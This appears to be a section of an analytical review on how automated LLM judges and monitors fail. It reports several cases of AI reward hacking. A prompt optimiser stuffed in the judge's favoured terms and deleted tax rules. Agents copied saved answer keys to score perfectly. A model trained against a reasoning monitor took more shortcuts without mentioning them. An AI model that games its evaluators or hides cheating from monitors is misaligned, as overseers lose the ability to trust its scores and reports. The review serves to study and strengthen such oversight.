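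A second judge can miss an error that another test would catch. One model that Wang and colleagues trained to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions. Its score on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, barely changed, going from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewarded the habits the model had learned in training. In their medical run, the self-praising model did lose ground on Arena-Hard, so the benchmark does not always miss this kind of bias.

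A large gap between the training score and the reference judge's score is a good reason to stop training, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the training score is reliable. Suppose that half of all training runs lead to serious over-scoring, and that the gap is large in 70 percent of those runs and in 5 percent of the others. The probability of serious over-scoring is then 93 percent after a large gap and still 24 percent after a small one.

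*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests a model trained with a rubric by having two other judges, one from a different model family, rate its answers without seeing the rubric. Both judges also received a correct answer for comparison, which makes them harder to mislead. The gains from training were only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they appeared under both judges and in both settings reported, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit the rubric. The paper overstates its case in arguing that a model exploiting its training reward could not produce such gains, because the deceptive Llama model did well with a judge that used different instructions and a different way of scoring.

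The reference judge also becomes less useful as a check when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose two versions of a chat agent both score 90 percent with the training judge, and 60 percent of each version's answers are actually helpful. The first version relies on errors that only the training judge makes, so the reference gives it 60 percent. The second relies on errors that both judges make, and the reference gives it 88 percent. A developer who goes by the reference score will choose the second version and report a gap of only 2 points between the judges. The more versions developers compare, the more likely they are to choose one that relies on shared errors. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the chosen version's outputs, and ten would have been enough in the case of the deceptive refusals.

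## Reports from agent loops and products in use

Researchers who study training on an automated judge choose the judge, the reference and the task in advance. Developers of working systems usually discover a judge's errors by accident, when someone reads the outputs or a second measurement disagrees with the score. The developers' reports show that these errors happen outside designed experiments, but not how often, because developers choose which incidents to publish and rarely run an unchanged system for comparison.

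### A prompt full of the judge's favourite words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of work with agents that review contracts, check compliance with company policy and assess code. The underlying models stayed the same while a second language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt. The software kept each new version that scored at least as well as the old one.

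In the compliance tests, an agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a rule, quotes the offending words and explains the decision. Human contract reviewers had already done the same work, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with theirs. The judge favoured certain technical terms, and the optimiser eventually added an instruction for the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble containing many of these terms. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding violations did not change.

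The independent evidence here is the agent's precision, apparently measured against the reviewers' decisions. Precision doesn't depend on which wording the judge prefers, but it doesn't measure the quality of explanations either, since an agent could learn to explain its findings better without finding violations more accurately. A stronger test would have had reviewers rate old and new explanations without knowing which was which. The compliance tests were also small, with between 9 and 19 cases each. No single number of cases in that range gives both percentages, so the two figures may come from different sets of cases, such as 3 of 13 and 12 of 15.

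Reference scores did not always prevent such errors. In an early version of the system, the optimiser was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could not read the judge's new output and silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software selected the broken prompt. Comparing every version of the judge with a constant score would have exposed the problem.

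In another case, some of the reference labels were wrong because a faulty import program had marked clauses as compliant when the reviewer had written the opposite. When the agent correctly objected that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the judge counted the objection as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised its score but made it worse at the task.

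### A judge tuned on a small subset

Wahi also tuned the code judge's prompt on a small subset of repositories until its scores exactly matched people's in 80 percent of cases. With the same prompt, the scores matched on only 28 of the full set of 54 repositories (51.9 percent). The paper gives the subset's size as 15 in two places and 10 in another. Fifteen is more likely, because senior engineers scored exactly 15 repositories.

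The full set includes the subset, so agreement on new code was lower than on the full set. If the subset had 15 items and the judge matched 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. If the subset had 10 items and the judge matched 8, it matched 20 of the other 44, or 45 percent.

Overfitting may not explain all of this drop. The engineers scored only the 15 repositories. A language model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so part of the drop may occur because the judge agrees less with that model than with people. Wahi discloses this and calls it an example of the problem the paper describes.

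Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement on the full set. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, which Wahi considers the most effective change. The result comes from a single run, in which the judge's scores matched exactly on five more repositories than in the previous round, but only three more than with the original prompt.

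### Frozen holdouts and trap cases

A frozen holdout is a set of test cases that the developer sets aside once, before optimisation begins, and never shows to the optimiser. Wahi's software normally sets aside about a fifth of the cases, with the same mix of passes and failures as the rest. After each round, it reports only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases. If the pass rate on the other cases rises and the held-out rate does not, the optimiser has probably fitted the prompt to the cases it can see.

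In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could shift the result by one. The smaller tests held out only four to eight cases, which Wahi compares to a smoke alarm.

A holdout can show that a prompt is overfitted to particular cases, but not that the judge makes the same error on all cases. The preamble full of technical terms, for example, would have raised the held-out score too. Detecting such an error requires an independent measure of the held-out cases, such as human ratings. Like a reference judge, a holdout also becomes less useful if developers use its results to choose between versions.

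Wahi discovered trap cases, or "canaries", by accident. The answer key for one of 47 contract cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, yet agents in some runs gave it and scored 47 out of 47. They had found saved results from earlier tests and were copying the expected answers. After Wahi removed the files and the agents' file tools, the score fell to 32 out of 47. In six tests, agents that copied answers always scored 100 percent, while scores without copying ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent.

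This is one of the few comparisons in the paper with something like a control, but removing the file tools changes two things at once. The agent can no longer copy the saved answers, and it may also lose legitimate help. In one test, four cases at first timed out because the prompt told the agent to open a reference file. Deleting the saved answers and keeping the tools would have shown how much of the inflation came from copying.

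Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. One trap is enough for an agent that copies every answer. If an agent copies only a share s of its answers, and traps are as likely as other cases to be among them, then k traps catch it with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k

If one trap catches an agent using the answers 30 percent of the time, five traps catch it 83 percent of the time. An agent that recognised the traps could still fail them deliberately. Traps also can't detect a prompt that uses the judge's vocabulary, because copying that vocabulary doesn't require access to the answers.

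Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed review by another language model and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Wahi did not run the same optimisation without the checks, so it is unclear how much lasting damage they prevented.

### Training, selection and prompts compared

Changing a model's weights, choosing among its outputs and rewriting its prompt can all exploit a judge's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks whether one of these methods is generally more vulnerable. The paper reports no new experiments with language models. It uses calculations on an invented system that can produce only five outputs:

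| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A badly overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while score B badly overrates the most common one, a. In the calculation, "training" can shift probability freely between outputs, at a cost for moving away from the starting point. "Selection" is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. The "prompt" can shift probability only in one fixed pattern and only up to a limit. Average true quality starts at 0.31 and develops as follows:

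| Method | Score A, highest quality | Score A, final quality | Score B, final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With score A, the prompt looks by far the safest, because its limited budget can't move most of the probability to the rare outputs. With score B, the worst output is already common, so a small push is enough to move most of the probability to it. Wahi concludes that no method is safer in general. A method's safety depends on how easily it can reach the outputs that the judge overrates. The final values also depend on how far the calculation pushes each method, so even the order within a column is not a general result.

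The comparison has a practical consequence for safeguards. Training often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, and this limits how fast the gap can grow. If scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can grow by at most

2 × √(KL / 2)

or 0.2 for a divergence of 0.02. A limit on the number of edits to a prompt gives no such guarantee, because one short instruction can change every output.

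### Fewer suspicious words, more shortcuts

Evaluators also use a model's written reasoning as a score. If the model mentions that it is about to cheat on a task, a monitor can flag it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

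*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. The solutions provided independent evidence because the model can't make them honest by describing them differently.

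The 61 percent figure measures vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts the model admitted. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by 26 percent, in line with the features in the solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model may have used fewer or milder words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

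Unlike most reports of this kind, Google's includes a comparison. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, each result comes from a single run, and the accidental run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

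### Search results and sales at Amazon

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used a sales experiment to check a corrected judge. They work on an Amazon shopping service in India, and its customers often mix Hindi and English in their searches. A language model rewrote the searches in one of two ways. Version 1 translated them and corrected mistakes, and version 2 also preserved Indian product terms such as "kurti".

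Before the launch, experts spent two hours labelling the results of 100 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of 8,400 more. Prediction-powered inference combined the two sets of judgments. The table gives the share of the top four results that were relevant under a strict definition. Amazon disguised the true levels, so only the differences between systems are meaningful.

| | Existing search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
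|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone (%) | 61.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Judge alone (%) | 74.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Judge corrected with human labels (%) | 55.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Change in daily sales in the experiment | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

Version 1 ranked first on both the corrected estimate and sales, but it also ranked first on the 100 human labels alone, without the judge. The paper reports six such comparisons, covering the top one, two or four results under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. Version 1 was ahead in all six on the human labels alone, but in only three on the corrected estimate. Divekar and Majumder report no margins of error for any of these differences. They gave the judge a weight of 0.95, close to its weight in plain prediction-powered inference, which can be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is weak.

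Divekar (2026) explains in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* that the uncorrected judge couldn't tell the systems apart because it overrated all of them by a similar amount. However, an equal error would cancel out in a comparison. The judge did score both new versions about 2.5 points above the existing search, but it didn't detect the smaller difference between the two new versions.

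The agreement with sales is also limited evidence. Both new versions beat the old search, so a coin toss would have picked the better one half the time. The version 2 used by customers also had an extra set of word-correction rules for searches with no stored rewrite. The January paper contradicts itself, since its list of lessons includes the statement that version 2 "initially appeared superior in offline analysis". Divekar and Majumder published in a conference track for deployed applications, and a team whose correction had failed the sales test would have had little reason to submit it.

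Random assignment makes sales a stronger anchor here, because it means the change in search caused the change in sales, apart from chance. However, sales do not measure quality. With version 1, orders per customer rose by 0.90 percent and the average price by 1.37 percent, so higher prices contributed more to the rise in sales than extra orders did. Divekar and Majumder infer that people found more valuable products, but a search system that favoured expensive goods could produce the same figures.

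Other behaviour is even more ambiguous. Customers looked 7.82 percent further down the results with version 1, which the paper counts as better engagement, but people also scroll further when they can't find what they want. Clicks depend on a result's position as well as its relevance, as Divekar and Majumder point out. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), which describes a similar project for an app store, reports that labels from language models helped most with rare searches because reliable data on user behaviour were missing. Sales and clicks therefore provide the least evidence about a judge's accuracy on rare searches, where developers most need its labels.

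For a chat agent, sales would be even weaker evidence for checking toxicity and quality scores. An agent that flattered customers into buying could raise sales while becoming less honest, and a veiled insult to one customer in a hundred would barely change total sales.

### Saving expert labels

GLIDE, a Python library from the French firm Emerton Data, packages prediction-powered inference for routine use. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested it on R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had labelled 52.5 percent of the conversations as risky, and these labels served as the reference. The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5 percent, 13 points more than the experts.

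The researchers hid all but 100 expert labels, estimated the share of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 100 labels and the judge's verdicts together were as informative as 143 to 157 labels alone. Adding the verdicts narrowed the 90 percent intervals by 16 to 20 percent. Sampling separately from each of the five fields in the data, such as finance and programming, worked best.

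The test simulates an audit and does not use data from a product in use, where risky conversations are normally much rarer. The published figures imply that the judge caught about 92 percent of risky conversations and wrongly flagged 36 percent of safe ones. If only 5 percent of conversations were risky and these error rates stayed the same, the judge's R² would fall from 0.35 to 0.06, and 100 labels combined with the judge's scores would give an estimate at most as precise as 107 labels alone.

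### Checking every week without constant false alarms

A product needs repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a company tests every week whether its chat agent's toxicity rate is above a limit, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent.

GLIDE instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however many batches the company checks. For each batch, people label a random sample, the judge scores the rest, and PPI++ estimates the toxicity rate. After t batches the lower bound is

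average of all estimates so far − √( 2(νη² + 1) / (t²η²) × log(1 + √(νη² + 1) / (2δ)) )

Here δ is the allowed probability of a false alarm over the whole life of the product, for instance 5 percent, and ν is the sum of the squared standard errors of the batch estimates. The constant η sets the number of batches after which the bound is tightest. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the limit.

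Unlimited checking requires a wider margin. With an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the bound at its tightest is about 2.8 standard errors below the average, compared with 1.6 for a single test. If each weekly estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, the 20-week average has a standard error of 0.38 points, and the margin is 1.1 points.

Fresh labels in every batch also correct for changes in the judge's errors, whereas a single transport test goes out of date. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per batch, or 2,600 a year for weekly checks, because the guarantee is only approximate and fails if batches are too small. They tested the monitor on simulated data, not on a live product.

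The monitor is slower to detect a new problem when the agent has a long good record. Suppose toxicity has been 10 percent, the limit is 12 percent, and an update suddenly raises toxicity to 20 percent. With weekly batches of 200 labels and a bound set to be tightest at 20 weeks, the alarm would typically come about four weeks after the update if the agent had been stable for five weeks, but about 15 weeks after it if the agent had been stable for 40. The delay grows because the monitor compares the limit with average toxicity over the product's whole history. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging only recent batches, which makes the monitor react faster.
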